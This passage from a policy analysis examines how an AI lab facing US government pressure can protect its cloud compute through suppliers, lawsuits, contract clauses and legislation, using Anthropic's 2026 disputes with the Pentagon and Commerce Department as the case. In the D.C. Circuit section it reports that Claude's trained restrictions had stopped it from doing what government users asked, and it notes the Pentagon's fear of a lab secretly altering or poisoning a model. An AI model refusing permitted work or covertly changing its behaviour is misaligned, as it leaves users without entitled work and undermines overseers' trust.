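Publishing its best model would also be expensive for a lab, because other companies could sell access to it and the lab could struggle to pay for training the next one. That training would still require a great deal of compute, so the lab would remain exposed to its suppliers. Marciniak notes that open weights lower some barriers to entry but do not end the dependence on advanced chips and large clouds.

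A lab can publish its weights only before an export order reaches it, because publishing them afterwards would export them to every country. The government might also restrict who may use open models. In July 2026, after reports that the government was considering limits on Chinese open models, a group representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to object. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a statement supporting open weights.

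### Suppliers as allies

The index by country treats four American suppliers as a single point of weakness, but these suppliers can also defend the lab. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic, and they have lobbyists and lawyers in Washington. Anthropic has also gained more backers. A 2026 funding announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, mentions $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, along with investments from the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. An official who threatens a lab with such backers risks opposition from much of the technology industry.

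The big cloud companies' support for Anthropic in March fits this argument, though none of them had to defy a lawful order to give it.

These allies' interests also differ from the lab's. Amazon profits if Anthropic survives and grows, whether or not Claude refuses to help with mass surveillance. An investor may therefore publicly defend the lab's access to compute while privately urging its executives to drop the disputed rule. Anthropic can ignore such advice because the suppliers' shares carry no votes, but that may be harder when it needs more money or chips.

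Adding suppliers can also make each one a weaker ally. Amazon would gain from dropping Anthropic if keeping it put more than an estimated $21 billion a year in federal revenue at risk. If ten companies shared Amazon's stake and contract equally, the threshold for each would be $2.1 billion, and one with a large federal business might well decide to drop Anthropic. A lab that fears a supplier's own decisions should want many suppliers, but one that fears the government may do better with three or four that would each lose a lot by dropping it. Anthropic's mix of large investors and smaller providers is a reasonable compromise.

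### How a new supplier can add risk

Each new supplier learns something about the lab, and a government needs only one that is willing to talk. Amazon's call to the White House in June would have been just as damaging if Anthropic had rented from ten other companies as well. Each new cloud also adds machines that hold the model's weights, and people who might steal them or let someone else in.

Running a model on more kinds of hardware brings more faults. In August 2025 a configuration error on Anthropic's TPU servers caused Claude to put Thai or Chinese characters into some answers to English questions. Users whose requests went to other chips did not see the fault, which made it harder to find. Anthropic took about a week to fix it. A similar fault in a safety filter could leave a model less protected on one company's chips than on another's.

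Suppliers that lend money create a further risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom's notes cover the rent on Anthropic's chips, and that the 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion at the start and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its promised funding to revenue targets. If an export order kept Claude off the market for several months, Anthropic might miss a target, and Google could withhold the money without any official asking it to.

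## Test whether the courts would protect a lab

Extra suppliers give a lab little protection against a government order that binds all of them, so the lab would have to challenge the order itself. Anthropic did this on 9 March 2026, when it sued the Pentagon in California and in Washington, D.C. By the end of September it had won in California, where the court struck down the ban that could have cut it off from its cloud suppliers, but lost in Washington, where the court let the Pentagon keep Claude out of military work.

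### The claims a lab can bring

The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says. To prove retaliation, a lab must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. This claim is easier to use for a lab that has argued publicly for its safety policy than for one that quietly turned down a contract term, because it is unsettled whether refusing to allow a use of software counts as speech.

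Officials also may not get a private company to suppress speech for them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what he had done. He sent the books back. The publishers sued and won in the Supreme Court, although the commission had no power to ban anything. In a dispute over AI, a cloud company would be like the distributor and the lab like the publishers.

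The Supreme Court applied the same rule in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case continue. They considered Vullo's tone, her power over Lloyd's, whether Lloyd's took her words as a threat and whether she mentioned consequences. A Pentagon official who called Amazon would have power over it, so the dispute would mostly be about what the official said and how Amazon understood it.

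A lab that won such a case would probably get no money. In 2025 an appeals court gave Vullo immunity from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. Federal officials have even stronger protection. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for retaliating against speech, so a lab can usually ask only for a court order to stop the retaliation.

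The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process requires the government to give a company notice and a chance to respond before taking away a legal right. If the government damages a company's reputation, the company is entitled to this protection only if it also loses something concrete, such as the right to compete for government contracts. Lawyers call this the stigma-plus rule.

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets courts cancel an agency's decision if it exceeds the agency's powers, skips a required procedure or has no reasoned basis. Courts can review only final decisions that have legal consequences, and a phone call to a supplier usually isn't one. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions, so the Act would have been little help to Anthropic in June.

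### The judgment in California

In the California case, Anthropic challenged the president's instruction to federal agencies, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the Pentagon's designation under section 3252. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael, the under secretary who had led the contract talks, called her decision "a disgrace".

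On 27 August, in her final judgment, Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. She relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael had argued in his memorandum that the risk grew when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". For two years before that, the military had used Claude under the same two restrictions, and officials had praised it.

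The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the penalties came only after he rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded. The government's lawyers had told her that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed, so she concluded that signing alone would not have spared Anthropic the penalties.

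That conclusion is open to doubt, because Michael was still offering Anthropic a deal on 4 March. Lin also argued from timing, noting that the penalties came a day after Amodei published his statement, but the statement was also Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, so the date fits both explanations. The officials' references to the press are much better evidence that they were punishing speech.

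Lin also ruled for Anthropic on due process. The company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. She thought an earlier chance to respond would have made a difference, because Michael had wrongly believed that Anthropic could shut down or alter a model already running on military systems.

On the Administrative Procedure Act claim, the government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. Its lawyers asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote. She declined, partly because he had never withdrawn the ban and the Pentagon could enforce it by "quietly declining" to hire contractors that ignored it.

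She also found several faults in the formal designation. Congress had written section 3252 to stop covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating the contract and finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government also changed its reasons during the case. It first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off in the middle of an operation, and later that the company might poison a future version.

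Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left agencies free to end their contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

The Washington case, in the D.C. Circuit, concerned a separate designation under 41 USC 4713. On 11 March, Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation while the case continued. The government argued that the court could not do this because the statute does not expressly mention such a power, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

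The D.C. Circuit refused the request on 8 April without settling that point. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war. According to the law firm Jones Walker, it also recognised that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", and it set an early date for argument. The judges asked, among other things, whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

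At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. They relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block work that the department considered necessary and allowed by contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

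This reasoning avoids the factual mistake that Lin found in Michael's memorandum. Anthropic cannot change a model that the military has installed, but it decides how to train the next one. But the Pentagon can test a new model before using it, and Lin found no evidence that its tests would miss a hidden change.

The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Henderson dissented over how the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk applied to Anthropic.

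If training a model to refuse certain requests can count as manipulating it, as the majority reads the statute, an agency could treat almost any lab's safeguards as a supply-chain risk. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary in key parts of the ruling and argues that Congress had different threats in mind. His objection is persuasive because the statute mentions manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that Congress meant hostile acts rather than a published usage policy.

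The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Pentagon could have changed suppliers through ordinary purchasing if it feared that Claude might refuse a request in combat. Lin noted that existing rules also give agencies ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required.

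Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many to base a forecast on. No decision had been reported by late November. If the court refuses or Anthropic loses again, the company can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

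The government had meanwhile appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. Both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court will have more reason to hear the case.

### What Anthropic can still sell

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders under different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The same conduct can fall outside section 3252, which requires an adversary, and inside section 4713, which does not. Neither court can overrule the other. Together they leave Anthropic in this position:

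| Who deals with Anthropic | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon | May exclude Claude from its systems |
| A defence contractor, in its Pentagon work | Must leave Claude out if the Pentagon excludes it |
| The same contractor, in other work | May use Claude |
| Other federal agencies | May buy Claude or choose another product |
| Private customers with no Pentagon work | May use Claude |
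| Cloud companies | May rent computers to Anthropic and sell Claude outside Pentagon work |

The two courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that officials were punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to a contract dispute. Both explanations can be partly true, but a court has to decide whether the government would have done the same without the criticism.

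Anthropic could still lose some of the protection it won in California. The administration could try to reimpose much of the president's federal ban by using section 4713 and the related statute on government-wide exclusions, although Anthropic would cite Lin's findings to argue that the motive had not changed. None of these statutes would let officials reimpose Hegseth's ban on private business.

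### Refusing to buy and punishing a lab

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a lawmaker. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher who criticised its spending. The Supreme Court held that judges must balance an employee's right to speak against the government's interest in running its services well. It later extended this test to contractors in a case about a Kansas rubbish collector who had criticised county officials.

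Lin decided that the balancing test did not apply to Anthropic, because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had told other companies whom they could do business with and had tried to make a public example of the lab. She added that Anthropic would also have won under that test.

The two rulings suggest roughly how far an agency can go against a lab that rejects its terms. It can usually decline to buy from the lab. It can also keep the lab's product out of the work that contractors do for the agency, at least while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands. It cannot order contractors to stop dealing with the lab in their private business. Only this last measure would have cut Anthropic off from its compute, and the government no longer defends it.

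A government may not end a contract merely to silence a critic, even when it is the customer. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, and the lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no. Lin thought the law on this was already settled. But an agency can often cite price, performance or a change of plans, and a lab would struggle to prove that these were excuses.

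The courts therefore offer little protection against ordinary bargaining. The Pentagon got several labs to loosen their policies by asking for a contract term, and none of those labs had an obvious legal claim. Judges have good reason to stay out of such negotiations, because an agency could hardly choose its own tools if it had to buy from every lab that disagreed with it.

Pressure to tighten a safety policy raises different problems. The Commerce Department issued its June order over a product it considered dangerous, so Anthropic would have needed evidence that the danger was an excuse. Hegseth's delight at the order might have been weak evidence of that, but he had not signed it.

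### How long protection takes

A lab that has lost its servers cannot wait long for a judge. These are the main dates in Anthropic's two suits:

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic files both suits | 9 March | 0 |
| Lin suspends the government's actions | 26 March | 17 |
| The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation | 8 April | 30 |
| Lin gives final judgment | 27 August | 171 |
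| The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon | 25 September | 200 |

Lin's temporary order probably helped Anthropic more than her final judgment did. Anthropic had told her that the penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The government did not ask for an emergency stay, so the order remained in force for five months while the case continued.

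Lin still did not suspend the ban until 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, because Anthropic took ten days to sue and Lin took another 17 to rule. If Anthropic's cloud suppliers had obeyed Hegseth at once, Claude could have been largely offline for most of that time. Ninety days' notice from a supplier would leave enough time for a temporary order, but not for a final judgment at the California court's pace. Other labs might wait longer than 17 days for a temporary order, since few will have public posts in which officials explain why they are punishing the lab.

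The June export order ended after 18 days through negotiation, without a court ruling. If Anthropic had sued at the same pace as in March, it would have waited nine days longer for a temporary court order, and its legal case would have been weaker. Negotiation was therefore faster, but it left the Commerce Department free to reimpose the controls.

There is no known ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the suit an Anthropic customer filed a week before the department lifted the controls. Judges normally dismiss a request to block an order that has already ended.

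Courts make an exception when the government could easily repeat its actions. Lin applied that exception to Anthropic in August because officials still defended what they had done and would not agree to a ban on doing it again. Legion could make a similar argument, since Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls. There may be no ruling on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it unless a court accepts that argument or the department issues another such order.

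Customer suits could still help labs. A customer that loses access has its own injury to sue over, and it can test the government's powers in court while the lab keeps a working relationship with officials.

### If a supplier gives way quietly

Suppose an official phones SpaceX to complain about Anthropic's safety policy, and a week later SpaceX gives Anthropic 90 days' notice that it is ending their lease. The lease lets SpaceX do this without giving a reason, so Anthropic would probably have no claim for breach of contract. It could sue the official, as the publishers did in *Bantam Books*, but it would first have to learn about the call.

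*Backpage v. Dart* (2015) is the most encouraging precedent for a lab. Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop processing payments for Backpage, a classified-advertising site with an adult section. Both companies stopped within days. Visa later said it had never felt threatened, but the appeals court gave this little weight because it thought a Visa executive would be unlikely to admit being afraid of a sheriff. The court ordered Dart to stop pressuring the companies, even though he had no regulatory power over them.

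A lab could use the same reasoning if its supplier denied that a call had influenced it. But Backpage had the sheriff's letter, and the companies acted almost immediately. A phone call in March followed by notice in June would be much weaker evidence, especially if the supplier could show that it needed the chips.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court explained what is missing from such a case. Two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court ruled 6–3 that they had no right to sue. They had not linked particular removals to particular officials, and the platforms had often started enforcing their own rules before the officials got involved. Because they wanted an order about future conduct, they also had to show that the same harm was likely to happen again.

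A lab would have one advantage over those users. A supplier that ends a contract worth billions of dollars makes a single, dated decision that its executives will have discussed in writing, whereas a platform removes millions of posts, many of them automatically. But a supplier can have a convincing commercial motive, particularly during a shortage. When SpaceX signed the lease, Musk wrote that the company might need the compute back, so SpaceX could cite a reason it had given before anyone complained.

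A lab also needs some facts before it can demand the supplier's emails, because judges dismiss complaints that rest on suspicion alone, usually before either side has to hand over documents. The lab might get those facts from a journalist, a former employee or a request for government records, but a careful official would leave few records to find. Lin's judgment may even encourage officials to be this careful, because Anthropic won largely on what officials had published.

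Even if Anthropic proved that the official made the call, it might not get the servers back. A court could order the official to stop and to tell SpaceX that it was free to serve Anthropic. But the court would have no ready basis for ordering SpaceX to resume service, because the Constitution limits what the government may do and SpaceX is a private company. By then, another customer might be using the servers. Anthropic could not easily recover its losses either, because the law that lets people sue the federal government for damages excludes claims for interference with a contract.

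## Write protections into contracts and law

A better contract could require a supplier to tell a lab about an official's phone call and bar it from ending service without a reason. But a contract cannot stop a lawful government order, so the lab also has an interest in how Congress writes the laws that authorize such orders.

### What standard cloud terms allow

The big cloud companies publish the terms they offer to ordinary customers. Labs that spend billions negotiate their own contracts, most of which are secret, but the published terms show what a supplier asks for when it writes the contract itself.

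The customer agreement Amazon published in 2025 allowed it to end the service for any reason on 30 days' notice, or immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". A request need not be a legal order, so a call like the one Senator Lieberman's staff made about WikiLeaks would probably qualify.

Google's terms were narrower. Google could suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably believed the law required it to, and it had to explain why if the customer asked, unless the law forbade that. A supplier could still make an honest mistake under this wording. For a day or two after Hegseth's announcement, a cautious lawyer might reasonably have believed the ban was binding.

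Seven kinds of clause matter most to a lab:

| Clause | Weak for the lab | Strong for the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Termination for convenience | Supplier may leave for any reason | Supplier may leave only for listed reasons, such as non-payment |
| Compliance with law | Covers government requests | Covers only binding written orders |
| Change in regulation | Supplier may leave if a new rule is a burden | Both sides must first try to adapt the service |
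| Suspension | Whole account, for as long as the supplier likes | Only the affected part, until the problem ends |
| Notice and wind-down | 30 or 90 days, then everything stops | Capacity falls in steps while the lab finds a replacement |
| Government contacts | Supplier may keep them to itself | Supplier must tell the lab, unless the law forbids it |
| Confidentiality | Protects stored data only | Also protects usage records, sales figures and test results |

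A gradual wind-down can halve the computing a lab loses when a supplier leaves. The invented lab gets 40% of its compute from supplier A and needs a year to replace it. If A left after 90 days, the lab would lose as much computing as it normally uses in 3.6 months. If A instead had to withdraw a quarter of its machines every three months, the loss would be 1.8 months.

### One clause under two kinds of pressure

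Suppose supplier A's contract has this weak clause: "Supplier may suspend or end the service at any time to comply with the law or a government request." A strong version might read: "Supplier may suspend the service only as far as a binding written order requires. Supplier will send Customer a copy of the order within 24 hours, unless the law forbids this, and restore the service when the order ends. Supplier will tell Customer within 24 hours of any informal government request to restrict the service."

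Suppose an official phones a cloud provider and asks it to stop serving an AI lab. Under the weak clause, the provider can switch off the lab's machines the same day without breaking the contract or mentioning the call. Under the strong clause, that shutdown would breach the contract, and the provider's executives can tell the official so. The lab also learns of the call by the next day, which gives it the evidence it would need to sue the official.

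If the Commerce Department sends A a valid order to stop foreigners from using the lab's newest model on A's servers, A can obey it under either version of the clause. Under the weak one, A might shut down the lab's whole account to be safe. Under the strong one, A must keep everything else running and send the lab the order, which the lab can challenge. The strong clause helps only if someone can separate foreign users from American ones, and Anthropic could not do that in June.

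### Making a promise expensive to break

A supplier might break even a strong clause if the penalty is small. Standard cloud terms usually cap the supplier's liability, often at about a year's fees, so a lab should ask that the cap not apply if the supplier cuts off service without a binding order.

Suppose SpaceX had promised in writing not to leave, and Anthropic had an 80% chance of recovering the cost of an emergency move, which PitchBook estimates at $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX's expected loss from leaving would then be $2.4 billion to $4 billion. The expected loss from the antitrust claim was $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion, even with tripled damages, because the claim had only a one-in-ten chance of success. The 80% is invented, but a clear written promise is far easier to enforce than a disputed doctrine.

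A court might also order the supplier to keep serving the lab. In *Laclede Gas v. Amoco Oil* (1975), a federal appeals court made Amoco continue to supply propane under a long-term contract, because the buyer probably could not have found another supply on similar terms. A lab could make the same argument during a chip shortage.

Amazon might agree to these protections for a customer that has promised it $100 billion, but a start-up will usually have to take the standard terms. A supplier that gives up its right to end the contract will probably want the lab to give up the same right. That would be a loss to Anthropic in the SpaceX lease, which it may want to end once cheaper capacity becomes available.

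### What a supplier may tell the government

In its standard terms, Amazon promised not to disclose a customer's content to a government unless the law or a binding order required it, and to warn the customer if it legally could. Content means what the customer stores and processes, so a lab would need separate wording to protect records of how many chips it uses, or anything the supplier learns as an investor or reseller.

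A contract should require the supplier to give the lab any report it makes to the government, no later than the government receives it. A complete ban on talking to officials would be a mistake. If Amazon's researchers had found that Claude could help someone build a biological weapon, the public would want Amazon to report it, and a court might well refuse to enforce the ban. In June, the reporting requirement would have let Amazon call the White House and ensured that Anthropic had the researchers' findings before the argument began.

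*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, a bill from two House members that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. If it passes, a lab's confidentiality clause may not apply to those reports.

### What no contract can do

No contract can override a valid order, such as a Defense Production Act order for a lab's rented machines. A court can also forbid a cloud company from telling a customer about a demand for that customer's data.

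A supplier can promise to resist a government order, but it must comply if the courts uphold the order. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European governments. A lab that wants protection from valid orders has to persuade legislators to limit them.

### A proposal to narrow the Pentagon's power

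The most detailed proposal is an amendment to the annual defence bill by George Whitesides, a Democratic congressman from California. It would rewrite section 3252, the statute behind the designation that the California court struck down. The text, which the House Armed Services Committee (2026) published with a package of other amendments in June, would require the Pentagon to do four things before it excluded an American company:

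1. Write down its evidence, the milder options it considered and why they would not work.
2. Give the company an unclassified summary detailed enough to answer.
3. Allow the company 30 days to respond.
4. Notify Congress that it is not acting for a forbidden purpose.

The forbidden purposes matter most to a lab. The Pentagon could not exclude a company, "directly or indirectly", for refusing to waive or renegotiate a contract term, or for declining a deal on terms an official proposed. Hegseth's February ultimatum fits this description almost exactly.

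If the defense secretary found an imminent threat, the Pentagon could act first and send its explanations within three days. This exception lifts the duty to give notice and wait, but not the ban on punishing a refusal. The amendment also expressly lets the Pentagon end existing contracts to reduce supply-chain risk.

The biggest gap in Whitesides's ban is that it doesn't change 41 USC 4713, the statute under which the Pentagon won in September. CCIA quotes Judge Henderson, who warned in her dissent that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk merely by being willing to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. If section 4713 had contained the ban, Anthropic would probably have won, because the majority itself found that the Pentagon acted over a refused contract term.

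The amendment would not have stopped Hegseth's post about commercial activity either, because he did not need a statute to write it. It also does not set a deadline for the courts or remove the disputed bar on reviewing secret decisions.

The House passed the defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America’s Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that only a committee had approved the Senate's version by mid-October. Whitesides's text will become law only if both chambers accept a final version that includes it.

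A broader attempt failed in committee. Representative Sam Liccardo proposed amending the Defense Production Act to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, according to *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. One objection was that Congress had not yet decided what to do about AI and should not settle it in an amendment.

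### A bill that would widen export controls

The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department the power to regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The bill is mainly meant to close a real gap in the law, which lets Chinese companies rent chips they are not allowed to buy. But its wording is much broader. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), it covers any foreign person who uses an item remotely over a network, and lets Commerce choose the items, the countries and the licence rules. The test is whether use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

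For an American lab, the bill would strengthen one of the weakest steps in the June order, the claim that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Commerce would still have to show that the model was a controlled item. The bill could also give officials a new way to act through suppliers, because Commerce might require Amazon to get a licence before foreign customers used Claude on its cloud or before a lab's foreign engineers used advanced chips remotely. Congress could reduce that risk by naming the countries the bill covers.

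An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act, from 2024, stalled in the Senate. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the current Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly. On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of bills on chip sales to China to the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant to include the Remote Access Security Act.

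### The voluntary review of new models

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The government can examine a model for up to 30 days, and classified tests determine which models qualify, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. The order states that it is not intended to create a mandatory licence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy might weaken America's technological lead.

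Ten days after he signed it, Commerce took Anthropic's two models off the market. The agencies had barely begun to design the review process, so the removal was hardly a fair test of it. But it showed labs that they could decline a voluntary review and still face a compulsory order, with no published standard for either.

The order also provides for "trusted partners", companies that may get early access to new models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government may ask these partners to disclose sensitive information and agree to ongoing collaboration. If a lab's cloud supplier became a partner, it could learn more about the lab's unreleased models and have regular contact with officials.

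Commerce could clarify its standard without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests publishing a control in an existing holding category of the export rules, so that every developer knows which abilities concern the government.

### Should a law say how to block a model?

No bill near passage sets out how the government may block a dangerous model. The closest is probably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would bar developers from deploying very large models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day. But developers would not need the department's approval to deploy, so the bill does not specify what evidence would justify keeping a tested model off the market.

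| Option | Is there a written standard? | Must anyone give reasons? | Is review quick? | Does it limit pressure on suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supplier contract | Yes, a binding order | Supplier passes on the order if it can | Perhaps weeks, for a temporary court order | Yes, though it binds only the supplier |
| Whitesides amendment | Yes, with forbidden purposes | Yes, in an unclassified summary | No deadline for courts | Only formal exclusions from Pentagon work |
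| Remote Access Security Act | A broad one | No more than export law now requires | No, courts have a narrow role | No, it adds a power over them |
| June executive order | Only a classified one | No, since labs can decline | No review process | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, the size of the training run | Sets no procedure for refusing a model | No special procedure | No |

The case against fixed procedures is that they may be too slow. A model that can break into computer networks could help thousands of criminals in its first week, so thirty days' notice would be too long. Officials may also be unable to reveal the intelligence behind their fears. Written thresholds go out of date too. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts the computation used in training, but Commerce was worried about hacking ability, which a smaller model may soon have.

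Open discretion is risky because officials can use it to punish people, as Judge Lin found they had done to Anthropic. A group of former defence and intelligence officials from both parties called the designation "a category error" and asked Congress to investigate it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*. An emergency exception does not fully solve this problem, because an official who wants to punish a lab can declare an emergency.

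Aviation law lets the government act quickly but still subjects its decision to outside review. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that finding. The board must rule on the emergency within five days and on the whole appeal within 60. If the same deadlines had applied to the June order, Anthropic could have had a ruling on the emergency by 19 June, eleven days before Commerce lifted the controls. The board would have needed people who could test an AI model and see classified evidence, and they would sometimes have been wrong, but a mistake does far less harm if it lasts a week rather than indefinitely.

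Under a law like this, officials could still privately ask the lab's cloud supplier to cut it off. To prevent this, Congress would have to forbid officials from asking a supplier for a cut-off they could not lawfully order, require them to record such contacts, and let the lab sue. None of the measures in the table does this, so for now the lab's best protection against a private request is the wording of its contract with the supplier.
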